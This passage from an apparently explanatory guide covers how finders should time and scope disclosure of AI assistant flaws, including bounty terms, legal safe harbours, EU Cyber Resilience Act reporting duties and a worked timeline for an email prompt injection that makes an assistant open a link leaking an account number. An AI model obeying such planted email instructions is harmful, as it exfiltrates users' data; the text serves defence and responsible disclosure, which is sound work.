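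Flaws can also pass from one supplier to another. Willis complains of an upstream gap, in which the maker of a component has released a fix but companies that use the component in their products haven't yet adopted it. The same gap can arise when a developer retrains a model but an application keeps calling the old version, or when an agent framework adds a safety check but the applications built on it don't update. In Wu and colleagues' study, framework makers were far more likely than application makers to acknowledge the report. A finder who waits only for framework makers to release a fix may publish while most users are still exposed.

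*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a coordination centre that passes each report to every affected company. Such a centre would have helped in the Grok case, where other companies whose assistants have a code tool presumably learned of the technique from a blog post.

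### Bounty terms and legal protection

A finder who submits through a bounty program may have given up the right to choose when to publish. Under Anthropic's confidentiality terms, for example, a finder couldn't post a Project Zero-style notice a week after reporting without the company's written consent.

It is best to settle when and how much to publish before sending the vendor anything. Project Zero includes its deadline in its first message to the vendor. An independent finder can do the same through the vendor's security contact, but gives up a possible reward. A finder who prefers the bounty can ask at submission what happens if the vendor rejects the report. A vendor that says a behaviour isn't a vulnerability has a weak case for keeping it secret, but the finder should still get written permission to publish. A finder who breaks the programme's rules by publishing could lose the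 payment and, more seriously, the protection of the programme's safe harbour.

Even when a safe harbour applies, it covers only the legal claims of the company that offers it. It doesn't bind prosecutors or the other services an attack passes through, such as a mail provider or the host of the server that receives the data.

Some countries legally protect people who report flaws, but the conditions may not suit those who want to publish. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* lists a 2016 French rule that protects people who report a flaw in good faith, provided they report it only to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. On a strict reading, the rule does not protect someone who also writes to the vendor or posts an advisory.

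### What EU law requires of vendors

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places duties on manufacturers, not on finders. According to HackerOne, manufacturers must adopt and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy, with full compliance due in December 2027. Some reporting duties began in September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must now warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, and a classifier update would presumably count as a mitigating measure.

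A researcher's demonstration on test accounts isn't active exploitation, so most of the findings described here wouldn't have triggered the duty. The duty would become relevant if a vendor found in its logs that criminals were using the same route.

Whether the Act covers a hosted assistant probably depends on how people access it. The Act covers hardware and software products, including remote processing that the manufacturer provides and that the product needs for one of its functions. This includes a browser such as Atlas and a phone or desktop app that relies on the vendor's servers. The Act probably doesn't cover an assistant that people reach only through a website, because it leaves most stand-alone online services to other EU rules. If a vendor offers the same assistant through both an app and a website, it could have to report a flaw only because the flaw affects the app. Regulators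 have not settled this, and a cautious vendor would report the flaw either way.

### Three decisions

Suppose that on 2 September 2026 a finder reported the inbox leak, in which an email makes an assistant open a link containing an account number. Day 45 is 17 October and day 90 is 1 December. When and how much the finder should publish depends on the vendor's response.

| Vendor's response | When to publish | What to publish | What to withhold |
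|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the assistant from opening links, 12 October | Late October, after a retest | The route, the trial counts, the vendor's change and the timeline | The email's exact wording |
| Updates a classifier, 12 October | 1 December at the latest | The danger, the settings affected, the retest results and ways to reduce exposure | The email, all variants, and which kinds of rewording still work |
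| Declines to act, 20 September | 17 October, with notice to the vendor | The danger, the vendor's stated reason and ways to reduce exposure | The email and any detail needed to rebuild it |

Once the vendor has closed the route, users have nothing to install, so the finder doesn't need to wait 30 days before publishing. Two weeks gives other vendors time to check whether their assistants open links in the same way. The finder can describe the route fully, because knowing about it no longer helps anyone attack this product. The email's wording may still hijack the assistant and work with another way of getting data out, so the finder can share it privately with researchers who need real examples to test defences, rather than publishing it.

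A patch may block the reported attack but leave others of the same class open. If the original email now fails but three of 60 reworded versions succeed, the finder should send the vendor that result and keep the original deadline. An extension makes sense if the vendor commits to changing the product by a certain date, such as blocking links by 15 December. It makes less sense for another filter update, because the finder could end up waiting indefinitely for one update after another. The published warning should tell customers that some versions still work, and that they can disconnect the mailbox or require approval before the assistant opens a link.

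If the vendor declines to fix the vulnerability, the finder should first check whether a poor report caused the refusal. Permiso's first report failed for lack of detail. A good check is to have a second person reproduce the attack from the written steps. The finder should then send the vendor one more message with that evidence and the planned publication date. If the vendor still declines, there is no fix to wait for, so the finder can publish earlier than in the classifier case. CERT/CC may also agree to contact the vendor, and companies sometimes answer a coordinator after ignoring an individual.

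If there is evidence that attackers are already using the technique, the finder should publish a warning the same day, regardless of all these dates, with the settings to change and the signs to look for in logs. Security teams will also need to see the actual emails. Bargury's comparison with malware works here because the attackers already have the text.
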